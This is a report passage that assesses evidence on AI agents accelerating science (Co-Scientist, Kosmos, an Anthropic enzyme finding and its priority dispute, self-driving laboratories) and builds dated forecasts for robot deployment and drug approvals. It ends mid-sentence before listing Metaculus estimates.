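A language-model agent can save researchers time by reading papers, proposing explanations, writing analysis code and planning experiments. A better language model therefore helps in every field at once. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes breadth as the main strength of language models, because they can combine literatures that few people read together. Their main weakness is that their plausible hypotheses are often false. A model may present an old idea as new or invent a mechanism that makes no physical sense, so someone has to check its proposals.

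The gain from agents depends on how much of a project is work they can do:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (h ÷ s + 1 − h)

Here h is the share of the project's time that goes into reading, thinking and analysis, and s is how many times faster agents do that part. If s is 10, a mathematics project with h at 95% would finish 6.9 times faster, while a laboratory project with h at 30% would finish only 1.4 times faster. With infinitely fast agents, the mathematics figure would rise to 20 and the laboratory figure would stay at about 1.4. These shares are illustrative, but the difference between the fields is large enough that it would remain even if the shares were considerably off.

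### Google's Co-Scientist

Co-Scientist is a group of agents that Google built on its language model Gemini. Some agents propose hypotheses, others criticize and rewrite them, and a ranking agent runs a tournament that gives each hypothesis an Elo rating. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) found that across 203 research goals, the ratings rose as the system used more compute on a goal, with no sign of levelling off.

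This resembles a scaling law for hypotheses, but the system awards the ratings itself. When biomedical experts ranked the output of four AI systems on 11 research goals, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), Co-Scientist had the best average rank, but its 2.36 was only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

The laboratory tests are better evidence. Experts chose which of the system's proposals to test in cells or in liver organoids (small lab-grown pieces of liver tissue).

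| Goal | Proposals tested | Proposals that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs for acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer | 5, chosen from the top 30 | 3 |
| Drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence for this leukemia | 3 | 1 |
| New drug targets for liver scarring | 3 | 2 |

Six of 11 is a high yield, but Gottweis and colleagues report no matching test of leukemia drugs that oncologists picked without the system. The experts' judgment may therefore account for part of the yield.

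The one success without earlier evidence, the compound KIRA6, was also selective for only some leukemia cells. It halved the viability of one leukemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 for a non-leukemia control line. Two other leukemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so they were less sensitive to KIRA6 than the control cells were.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that results like these justify only the narrow claim that the system, under expert guidance, generated candidates supported by cell experiments. For example, binimetinib, one of the three drugs that worked in the first test, had already shown limited benefit in a Phase II trial of patients whose leukemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist proposed it for untreated patients instead, and cell experiments alone can't show whether it would help them.

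In a different kind of test, researchers asked the system how certain mobile pieces of DNA, which carry antibiotic-resistance genes, spread between species of bacteria. Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis was that these pieces attach to the tails of different viruses. The researchers had already found this in experiments but had not published it, so they knew the question had an answer and could recognize it at once. In ordinary research, someone would have had to test the hypothesis.

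### Robin and Kosmos

FutureHouse, a US nonprofit, built Robin to connect literature search with data analysis. The researchers asked Robin for treatments for dry macular degeneration, an eye disease that destroys central vision. Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris and suggested drugs to test. It then analyzed the results of the cell experiments and used them to choose the next drugs. The strongest compound was ripasudil, which doctors already use for glaucoma.

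*Robin* (2025) notes that researchers had suggested this class of drugs for the wet form of the disease. The new idea was to use these drugs for the dry form because of their effect on debris. The result shows that an agent can usefully recombine published findings, but the evidence comes from cells rather than patients.

Kosmos, a later system from several of the same researchers, works on existing datasets and runs no experiments. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (*Kosmos*, 2025) gave it a dataset and an open-ended goal and let it work for up to 12 hours. In an average run, it read about 1,500 papers and executed 42,000 lines of code. Collaborators estimated that a full run did the equivalent of six months of their own research, but this is an impression, because they did not time people doing the same work.

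Independent scientists judged 79.4% of the statements in its reports accurate. The rate was about 86% for statements about data analysis but 58% for interpretations of the findings. If a conclusion rests on five independent statements that are each 79.4% likely to be right, there is a 32% chance that all five are right. Someone has to find the errors, and it is unclear whether the six-month estimate includes that work.

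### The enzyme claim

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude had found the system with only "high-level direction" from the company's scientists. Claude agents searched for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a search of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins.

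About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. They picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed the list to 20. One agent noticed a repeating stretch of DNA beside an odd enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks or months to do the same search.

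Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that a 2021 paper had already described parts of the system, namely such an enzyme in one of these viruses and the non-coding DNA next to it. Anthropic's contribution was to recognize the repeats and link them with a neighbouring gene as one family of systems.

The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, says Anthropic's finding is essentially the same as his own unpublished one. By his account, he first found the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. His group had used the same experimental data that Anthropic says its agents located themselves, and he had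 uploaded drafts of his thesis and manuscripts to Claude.

Mestre told CNN that he cannot show that Anthropic took his work. He thinks the model may have learned from his material, but finds it more plausible that people supplied more knowledge and direction than Anthropic's description of the search suggests. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team could not see those conversations.

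The dispute affects how much the case shows about speed. If the agents worked independently, they took 21 hours to reach a finding that took specialists far longer, which is evidence of speed even though the agents came second. If unpublished work or strong hints from experts guided them, the 21 hours leave out most of the effort. Yoon and colleagues cite session transcripts in which Claude spotted the repeats by reading the DNA directly. The transcripts support independence at that step but cannot show what the model had learned in training.

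In November, researchers at Ginkgo, a US company that runs experiments to order, tested several of the enzymes. *Anyone, Anywhere Can Be An Experimental Biochemist* (Omics! Omics!, 2026), whose author works at Ginkgo, reports that more than one of them copies RNA into DNA. The experiment cost $14,000 at list prices. It confirms a basic chemical activity, but nobody yet knows what the system does for the virus or whether it can edit genes. Nobody uses the system, so it is not yet a realized discovery.

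Several of the best results from agents match work that people had already done, including Co-Scientist's hypothesis about resistance genes and three of the seven findings that Mitchener and colleagues highlight. Such results are easy to check because the answer is already known, but they are weak evidence of how often an agent would be right about an open question.

### Mathematics and computational research

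A computer can check a mathematical proof without an experiment if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and that the average result used about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each family answers one problem, OpenAI published results for about 9% of the problems.

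Most of the work still awaits independent checks. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the collection, and the error rate is at least that high because specialists had barely begun to read it. About 42% of the main results had a formal version in Lean, which would be roughly 156 results whose logic a computer has checked if each family has one main result.

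A Lean check does not show that a result is new or important, and someone must still confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. OpenAI consulted an independent panel of mathematicians on the release, but the panel has not endorsed the results. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports the panel's view that people will need time after publication to understand the work. A count of realized discoveries in mathematics should therefore include only results that others have verified and built on, and by that standard the October total is still close to zero.

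Machine-learning research also runs on computers, but its conclusions are harder to check than a proof. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they suggest that research requiring judgment about what an experiment has shown will progress more slowly than the software time-horizon trend, which comes from tasks with clear success criteria.

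### Direct comparisons and combined systems

Few tests compare general and specialized models on the same scientific task. Mathematics has the clearest case of a general model overtaking a specialized one. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports OpenAI's claim that it had not trained the model specifically for the contest. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's specialized system AlphaProof and a geometry program had together scored 28 on a different set of problems, so the comparison is not exact.

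*Leveraging large language models for predictive chemistry* (Jablonka et al., 2024) compared a fine-tuned version of the language model GPT-3 with conventional machine-learning models built to predict properties of molecules and materials. GPT-3 matched or beat them in many cases, especially when there was little data. In predicting the structure of certain metal alloys, GPT-3 fine-tuned on about 50 examples matched a model trained on more than 1,000. General models may therefore have their largest advantage in fields without large datasets, while specialized models have much more to learn from in fields with hundreds of thousands of consistent measurements.

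Agents can also call specialized models as tools, as Co-Scientist does. Omics! Omics!'s *Recombination-Based Autonomous Protein Structure-Function Search* (2026) describes a preprint by Brooks, Notin and Romero in which an agent used a protein-generating model to choose successive experiments. The researchers cut six related enzymes into eight segments each. Segments from different enzymes can be joined, so 48 pieces of DNA can make 6^8, or about 1.7 million, different enzymes. The agent could test new designs in each round without anyone ordering more DNA.

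Combining specialized models with language-model agents makes the choice between them less stark, but a forecaster still can't apply the faster trend to the whole system. AlphaFold 3 misplaces about a quarter of the small molecules in the PoseBusters benchmark. An agent that calls it will receive those wrong predictions however good its language model is, although a better agent might recognize some of them. The forecaster therefore has to work out which step limits the combined system's results.

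### Will laboratory science lag behind?

Many researchers expect mathematics and software to speed up long before laboratory science. Scripps News quotes Yuval Elani, who works on biochemical technologies at Imperial College London, as saying that biology is not maths, because testing ideas automatically requires a robot that can do the fiddly one-off tasks a good student does almost instinctively. He doesn't think automation is close to that. Advice from a model does not readily replace bench skill either. In a randomized trial, language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' performance on the main laboratory outcome.

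Agents could reduce the number of experiments a project needs. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) combines a language model with Bayesian experiment design, which picks the experiment expected to be most informative about competing explanations. Suppose there are 1,000 possible explanations and one is right. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average. If each experiment rules out half of the remaining explanations, ten experiments are enough.

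Under the earlier formula, halving the number of experiments would raise the laboratory project's speed-up from 1.4 to 2.6. Cutting them by 90% would raise it to 10, ahead of the mathematics project. The argument that laboratory science must lag is therefore weaker in fields where scientists run many exploratory tests.

Real measurements are noisy, and experiments seldom divide the possibilities in half. Choosing experiments better also cannot shorten those that must measure effects over a set period. Insilico's final-stage trial of rentosertib follows patients for 52 weeks because doctors need to know what happens over that time. Choosing better drug targets could still raise the number of approvals by reducing failures in Phase II, but AI-discovered drugs have not yet done better than others in that phase.

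### Which trend to use in each field

If a computer can check the result, the frontier-agent trend is usually the better guide. If checking needs new measurements but a large archive holds examples of the desired output, a specialized model's scaling curve usually gives the better forecast of prediction quality. With neither a computer check nor such an archive, the speed of experiments tends to matter more than either trend.

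| Field | Is checking cheap? | Does the data exist? | Time per experiment | What to extrapolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics, software with tests | Yes | Little needed | None, or minutes | Frontier agents |
| Machine-learning research | Partly | Mostly | Hours to weeks | Frontier agents, with a delay for judgment |
| Weather, protein shapes | Yes for weather, less so for proteins | Yes | Days for weather, often months for a new structure | Specialized models |
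| Finding new enzymes in genomes | Fairly, at thousands of dollars a test | Yes | Weeks | Agents for candidates, laboratory capacity for confirmed enzymes |
| New materials | Only in simulation | Few recipes and failures | Days to months | Rate of synthesis |
| New drugs | No | Few failures on record | Years | Trial success rates and lengths |

The table can list two answers for one field because the early and late stages move at different speeds. A forecast of how many drug candidates companies propose could reasonably follow the agent trend, but a forecast of how many drugs doctors prescribe should follow the record of trials, adjusted only if Phase II results improve.

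For a field that is not in the table, a forecaster can ask a few laboratories what share of a typical project's time is spent waiting for experiments. If it is more than half, agents that only think faster will make projects less than twice as fast. Evidence that the laboratories now need fewer experiments per result would justify forecasting faster progress.

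## Self-driving laboratories as a source of data

Faster thinking does little to speed up a project that spends most of its time waiting for experiments. Self-driving laboratories, where machines choose and run the experiments, might help more. They could also supply some of the measurements that scientific models lack.

### How the loop works

1. A model proposes a batch of experiments.
2. Software checks that the machines can carry them out.
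3. Robots mix, heat or incubate the samples.
4. Instruments measure the results.
5. The model takes in the results and proposes the next batch.

Many self-driving laboratories choose the next experiment by Bayesian optimization. The software fits a statistical model to the results so far, then uses it to predict the result for every untried setting and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. A selection rule combines the prediction and its uncertainty into a score for each candidate. One common rule, expected improvement, scores a candidate by the average amount it would beat the best result so far, counting outcomes that fall short as zero.

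Suppose the best yield so far is 60%. The model predicts 61% for one recipe, give or take 1 point, and 55% for another, give or take 15. The expected improvement is 1.1 points for the first and 3.8 for the second, so the software tries the second. Its predicted yield is lower, but it has a much better chance of a large gain.

### Measuring the gain

Researchers compare a self-driving laboratory with a reference method, usually random search:

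acceleration factor = experiments the reference needs ÷ experiments the laboratory needs

Both counts are for reaching the same result. The enhancement factor instead divides the laboratory's best result by the reference's best result after the same number of experiments.

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, found acceleration factors from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. Random search takes 69 experiments to have a 50% chance of finding a result in the top 1%. A self-driving laboratory with an acceleration factor of 6 would need about 12.

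The median probably overstates the gain over a competent scientist, who does not choose experiments at random. In one benchmark, 50 expert chemists got 15% higher yields than the optimizer over the first five experiments, but the optimizer overtook them by the fifteenth. In a simple search for the best temperature, people needed 13 or 14 trials, about 1.3 times as many as the software's ten. Only 40% of the 111 studies that Adesiji and colleagues checked reported a benchmark, and laboratories that gained little may have been less likely to report one.

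The enhancement factor peaked at 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable variable and then fell, because random search eventually finds good settings too.

*Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments*, from the US national laboratory PNNL, reports that robots can also run 5 to 10 times as many experiments as would be practical by hand. Multiplying that by 6 gives a combined gain of 30 to 60 times, but only over a person who chooses experiments at random. If the factor is 1.3 instead of 6, the combined gain is 6.5 to 13 times.

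### The A-Lab and its critics

Berkeley's A-Lab makes inorganic powders. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, gave it 58 target compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or nearly so. Models trained on published recipes proposed up to five recipes for each target. Robots mixed and heated the powders and measured how they scattered X-rays. Software then used the X-ray pattern to identify which compounds had formed. If the target made up half or less of the product, another program used the failed attempts to suggest a new recipe.

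After 17 days, the A-Lab team claimed to have made 41 of its 58 target materials and presented them as new. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none were new. They judged that two thirds were probably known compounds in which different elements randomly share positions in the crystal. The calculations had assumed that each element keeps its own positions, and the two arrangements can produce nearly identical X-ray patterns. They also concluded that automated analysis of these patterns is not yet reliable.

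The *Author Correction* by Szymanski and colleagues lowers the count of successes to 36 of 57. Four results were inconclusive, and one target had been in the training data by mistake. The correction also explains that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The corrected paper counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes, so the correction did not settle the dispute over novelty in the A-Lab's favour. Secondary sources may still give the old figure.

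According to the corrected paper, recipes based on the literature produced 30 of the 36 compounds, so the loop's learning from failed attempts added only six.

Independent evidence suggests that few predicted compounds are both new and have the predicted structure. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 compounds from three public databases by melting the ingredients in an electric arc. Three formed a predicted ordered structure and had not been reported before, a yield of 9%. The yield depends heavily on the chemistry. The paper cites one group that succeeded with 15 of 16 predictions in a well-understood family of compounds, and another that failed with all 15 of its sulfides and selenides.

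### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's protein mixtures

OpenAI and Ginkgo used a self-driving laboratory to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This method produces proteins in a mixture of DNA, cell extract and other chemicals instead of in living cells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 designed plates of 78 mixtures, each repeated four times. Software rejected designs that the machines could not run. Ginkgo's robots then prepared the plates and measured the protein by its fluorescence, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

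Over six months, the laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates and produced almost 150,000 data points. The six rounds of GPT-5's designs covered 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

GPT-5 was responsible for only part of this saving. Cell extract and DNA made up over 90% of the cost of the earlier record mixture. Ginkgo's standard procedure used 25% extract and 5 nanomolar DNA in every mixture, compared with 30% and 8.7 nanomolar in the record mixture. Using less of both accounts for roughly half of the saving, and higher yield accounts for most of the rest. Between the third and fourth rounds, people also improved the extract and the DNA, gave GPT-5 internet access and data-analysis tools, and showed it the paper describing the previous record.

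Smith and colleagues compared their result with that record, not with random search or conventional optimization on the same equipment. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can run such a campaign, but it does not give an acceleration factor. GPT-5 made few basic errors, and only two of the 480 plates had serious design flaws.

### What companies claim

Periodic Labs, a US start-up that raised $300 million in 2025, wants to build AI scientists and laboratories for them to run. In its launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), the company says its laboratories will supply data that "exists nowhere else", including failed experiments, and sets a goal of finding better superconductors. Dataconomy (2025) reports that the company plans to compile all the physical data its experiments produce. Co-founder Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT,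 thinks AI should move from mathematics to the laboratory, according to 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026).

When Lila Sciences, another US company, launched publicly in March 2025, it said its system had already found new antibodies and new catalysts for making hydrogen. *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that Lila has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Lila's claims would be more useful for forecasting if the company published success rates and measurement counts, as the A-Lab and Ginkgo teams did.

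Rock-Torcivia also reports that Radical AI, whose chief science officer helped lead the A-Lab work, can make and test more than 25 alloys a day. The same article repeats a claim that researchers using AI discover 44% more materials. That number matches the one in the paper MIT disavowed, so forecasters should not use it.

### How long a large dataset would take

Leeman and colleagues put the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, a standard record of known materials, at about 200,000 entries. The Protein Data Bank has about 230,000 structures. The table shows how long laboratories would take to produce as many results if they ran every day at documented or claimed rates.

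| Result counted | Per day | 200,000 results: one laboratory / 100 laboratories | 230,000 results: one laboratory / 100 laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target compounds the A-Lab made | 2.1 | 260 years / 2.6 years | 300 years / 3 years |
| Recipes the A-Lab tried | 21 | 26 years / 3 months | 30 years / 4 months |
| Alloys, by Radical AI's claim | 25 | 22 years / 3 months | 25 years / 3 months |
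| Protein mixtures at Ginkgo | About 200 | 2.8 years / 10 days | 3.2 years / 12 days |

The table compares only the number of results. None of these laboratories measures protein structures. A structure gives the positions of thousands of atoms, while a test of a protein mixture gives one concentration.

A database of new compounds would take much longer to build. The A-Lab tried about 3.4 targets a day. If only 9% formed as predicted and were new, as in Di Gianluca and colleagues' test, one laboratory would need about 1,850 years to make 200,000 new compounds, and 100 laboratories would need more than 18 years.

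Each of Ginkgo's reactions had a volume of 20 microlitres. At the best mixture's price, the ingredients cost about 2.6 cents per reaction, or about 10 cents for the four repeats of each mixture. The full cost is higher because these figures exclude plates, instruments and staff.

Solid materials cost more to test. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory like the A-Lab costs $5 million a year to run. Each recipe would then cost about $660 and each compound made about $6,500, so 200,000 compounds would cost about $1.3 billion. A government or a large company could pay that, and replacing the Protein Data Bank would cost far more. But if only new compounds counted, and 9% of the targets yielded one, the total would be about $9 billion.

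### Optimizing one problem or training a general model

Ginkgo's 150,000 data points all concern one protein in one kind of cell extract. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best mixtures on 12 other proteins, six appeared on a standard gel, and a more sensitive test detected nine. The mixture is therefore useful beyond the original protein, but the other proteins may need mixtures optimized for them.

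Optimization also produces lopsided data, because the software keeps testing near the best results and leaves much of the range unexplored. A general model needs varied examples, as robot policies do. Laboratories can collect more varied data by testing wherever the model is most uncertain, but this may delay finding the best result. *Autonomous Materials Exploration* (2026) offers some evidence of this trade-off: a strategy that used information about crystal phases to seek better results beat uncertainty-based sampling in the long run. After 100 experiments, the two best strategies had found results 1.8 and 2 times as good as those from random search.

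The A-Lab recorded 88 reactions between pairs of compounds and reused them to predict the outcomes of some recipes without running them. This cut the number of recipes to consider by up to 80%. But its 353 recipes are far too few to train a general model of how to make materials.

So far, published campaigns have mostly produced data for solving one problem each. Periodic Labs wants to collect data for general models, and its investor a16z argues that published measurements are too noisy to train good ones. To test whether a laboratory's data is general, researchers could train a model on it and measure how much the data improves the model's predictions for a type of chemistry the laboratory never tried.

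Failed experiments are especially useful for training because journals seldom publish them. About 70% of the A-Lab's recipes failed, and each failure could help a model learn which reactions to avoid. But the record must show whether the chemistry or the equipment failed. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording both the conditions the software requested and those the machines produced, and counting attempted, valid and confirmed experiments separately. In one of GPT-5's faulty plates, a unit-conversion error left only glucose and ribose in each well. If the record had listed the intended mixtures, a model trained on it would have learned that they produce no protein.

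### What machines cannot speed up

The A-Lab works in open air, so it can make only compounds that air does not damage. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) notes that this rules out important groups of materials, such as halides. It describes a new version of the A-Lab inside a glovebox, a sealed chamber, that can handle them. Each extension of this kind needs new equipment, so a forecaster should not assume that one laboratory design can cover all of chemistry.

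Tests in biomedicine are slow, costly and only partly informative, as Zitnik points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026). Even if choosing experiments well cut the number needed to ten, running them one after another would take about eight days at 20 hours each, but two and a half years if each were a three-month animal study. Adding machines allows more experiments per round without shortening the round.

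Software can also propose far more hypotheses than a laboratory tests. *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments* (The Brighter Side of News) reports that a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden produced 1,933 hypotheses about yeast involving 16 amino acids, and that the team chose five of those amino acids for experiments.

**People.** Ginkgo's reactions usually incubated for 20 hours, so the six rounds needed only about five days of incubation if each round's plates ran together. The campaign took six months because it also involved running hundreds of plates, buying reagents that GPT-5 had suggested and improving the cell extract. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' protocols, prepared the reagents and loaded the machines. PNNL says that a scientist and an engineer can need weeks to set up one experiment on a laboratory robot, and it has built a language-model agent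 to shorten that step. Robots that run overnight can also break down overnight, and *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes the graduate students who fix them.

Robots with better general dexterity could take over some of the loading and repairs. Until then, a forecast of 100 times as many laboratories also has to include 100 times as many technicians, unless each technician can look after more machines.

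## Combining the estimates into a dated forecast

Four stages separate today's robots from machines that do most physical work. Developers must collect enough data or find a substitute, make robots reliable, build them in large numbers and install them. Some stages can run at the same time, so a forecaster has to subtract the overlap:

date of wide use = start + data + reliability + production + installation − overlap

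### A fast and a slow case for physical work

For each case, the table gives the date when robots can do more than half of the hours of manual work (capable) and the date when they do (in wide use). Every input is an assumption, although most come from earlier estimates.

| Input | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Useful hours of data at the end of 2026 | 1 million | 1 million |
| Hours needed | 4 million | 900 million |
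| Growth of the largest dataset | Triples every year | Doubles every year |
| Time to collect the data | 1.3 years | 9.8 years |
| Time to make robots reliable | 3 years | 6 years |
| Overlap between data and reliability | 1 year | 1 year |
| **Robots are capable** | **Spring 2030** | **Late 2041** |
| Speed compared with a person | The same | A quarter |
| Humanoids needed for half of manual hours | 270 million | 1.1 billion |
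| Yearly output three years after demand jumps | 10 million | 3 million |
| Time to build them, if output then doubles every year | 7.4 years | 11.2 years |
| Head start from building factories early | 2 years | None |
| Extra delay for installation | None | 3 years |
| **Robots are in wide use** | **Late 2035** | **About 2056** |

The 4 million hours are a rounded estimate for 10,000 easy tasks, and the 900 million hours come from extending Xiaomi's curve to 99% success. The six years for reliability are based on self-driving cars, and the fast case assumes three.

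The installation delay accounts for a shortage of technicians. At 40 hours per robot, the fast case would need about 4 million full-time installers by 2035, and the slow case about 17 million by the 2050s. The slow case is pessimistic in assuming that robots still work at a quarter of human speed after 15 years of development.

Neither the fast case nor the slow case is a good central forecast, because each needs all seven of the inputs that differ between them to go the same way. If each input independently had an even chance of taking its fast or slow value, all seven would be fast only 1 time in 128, and all slow just as rarely. The average dates would be about 2035 for capability and 2045 for wide use. The even odds are only an illustration. The inputs are probably linked, since investors who pay for data would also pay for factories, so each extreme is probably more likely than 1 in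 128.

Changing one input of the fast case at a time shows which matters most.

| Change to the fast case | Delay to wide use |
|---|---|
| 900 million hours needed | 4.9 years |
| Dataset only doubles every year | 0.7 years |
| Both changes to data | 8.5 years |
| Six years to make robots reliable | 3 years |
| Extra delay for installation | 3 years |
| Robots work at a quarter of human speed | 2 years |
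| No early factories | 2 years |
| Output of 3 million instead of 10 million | 1.7 years |

The data requirement affects the date most, and data is also the easiest input to change with money. If a developer in the slow case paid enough people to record all 900 million hours in two years, wide use would arrive around 2048, eight years sooner. In the fast case, a frontier model that removed the need for new data would save only about three months, because the reliability work would still take three years.

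Overlap could shorten the slow case too. Developers could do all six years of reliability work during the ten years of data collection, saving another five years. Manufacturers can also build factories before robots are ready, but they risk tooling up for the wrong hand design. Training on the full dataset cannot finish until data collection ends.

### A shorter case for laboratory science

The example for science is a doubling of yearly drug approvals. Suppose 30 AI-designed drugs enter trials in 2026, a guess based on the 117 already in trials. Companies must then raise that number until an extra 79 drugs reach patients each year, equal to the number of new medicines in 2025.

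| Input | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Phase II success rate | 60% | 40% |
| Share of drugs entering trials that reach patients | 26% | 17.5% |
| AI-designed drugs that must enter trials each year | 300 | 450 |
| Doubling time of that number | 1 year | 3 years |
| Time to reach it | 3.3 years | 11.7 years |
| Trials and approval | 7 years | 10 years |
| **Approvals double** | **2037** | **2048** |

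Approvals would have to stay at that level for three years to meet the target, so a forecaster could confirm that it was met only at the end of 2039 or 2050. Both dates are somewhat too early because some AI-designed drugs would replace conventional ones.

The forecast depends most on how fast the number of trials grows. If that number doubled every three years instead of every year, the date in the fast case would move back by nearly seven years. Raising Phase II success from 40% to 60% would bring the date forward by less than a year in the fast case and less than two years in the slow one. Even if companies could start all the extra trials in January 2027, approvals would not double before 2034.

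### What published forecasts assume about data

Published robot forecasts differ mostly on the first two stages. Goldberg gives no year, and his 100,000-year gap assumes that robots need at least as much data as language models and that data collection never speeds up.

Rodney Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to score them every year until 2050. Many take the form "no earlier than" a given year. He predicted that dexterous robot hands would become generally available between 2030 and 2040. He also predicted that a robot able to get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter, would appear in a laboratory no earlier than 2026, as an expensive product no earlier than 2030, and as an affordable one no earlier than 2035.

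In January 2026, Brooks judged that his predictions had held up well but he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. Later that year, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he scored two robot predictions early. He had said that before 2028 robots would not help elderly people with several physical tasks or carry parcels from a van to inside the front door. He counted both predictions as correct because he had seen no convincing demonstration of either task. He also thinks his dates for home robots may be too early.

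A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens sooner, so it counts as correct even if the event never happens. Brooks's scores show that he was right to doubt faster timelines, but not that his dates are good estimates of when things will happen.

He does not estimate how much data robots need. He argues from the slow progress of robot hands and the messiness of real homes, where one of his companies has placed 55 million cleaning robots. He has since predicted that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". If he is right, the fast case fails unless robots can do half of manual work with simple hands. Denain and Rivière give some support for this, since Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers.

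Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor who co-founded Physical Intelligence, gave a much earlier date in September 2025. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Patel pressed him to name a year, and Levine said five years was a good median for a robot that could run a house on its own. He also hoped a robot would be doing some useful job for real customers within one or two years. Dyna's towel-folding robots arguably met that lower standard by February 2026.

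Levine thought robot datasets were 10 to 100 times smaller than those used to train models on text and images together. He did not know how much more data robots would need, and preferred to ask how much they needed to start a "flywheel", in which robots collect data while doing useful work. His date therefore depends on deployment replacing paid collection. He said his company had not hired 100 times as many operators because it first had to learn which kinds of data improve reliability and speed.

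Patel inferred that a robot able to run a house could do most blue-collar work. Levine declined to say what share of physical labour robots could do by 2030, so a forecaster should not treat that year as his date for the physical automation target. Traders on the prediction market Manifold were about as optimistic as Levine about home robots. In December 2025, the market *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* put the chance of one before 2030 at 49%.

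Elon Musk's dates for Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, have slipped repeatedly. In April 2024 he said the robots would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of that year. *Tesla's humanoid robots are going to arrive a bit later* (Morris, 2024) reports that in July he moved useful robots for Tesla itself to 2025 and, "hopefully", high production for other companies to 2026.

Tesla had aimed to make 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026. By October 2025, Musk hoped only to start mass production by the end of 2026 (TMTPost, *Tesla's Elon Musk Scales Down Optimus Production Plan and Robotaxi Expansion Target*). Hawkins thought it unlikely that Tesla had reached 5,000 (*Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*, 2026).

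Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026) reports that in April Musk expected production to begin in late July or August and to be "quite slow" at first. Two years earlier, the promise had been that robots would be at work by December 2024, at least 19 months before the new date for starting production. These production targets include no estimate of the data the robots need.

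In a 2025 podcast, Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI estimated that AI would be able to do all cognitive tasks as cheaply as people by 2034 or 2035. One of them expected physical work to take longer, mainly because manufacturers would have to build billions of robots. The other doubted the delay would be long, because AI could guide unskilled workers through skilled jobs and test a great many cheaper robot designs at once.

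Neither treated data as the main obstacle. They also listed fine motor control among the cognitive tasks that might take longest, so their date for cognitive work already includes some of the time needed to develop capable robots.

The AI Futures Project's current model gives no date for robots, and the group's *AI 2027* scenario assumes that a shortage of robot data causes almost no delay.

**Metaculus.** Epoch AI released a set of robotics questions on Metaculus alongside Denain and Rivière's production report. In mid-October 2026 the Metaculus estimates were:

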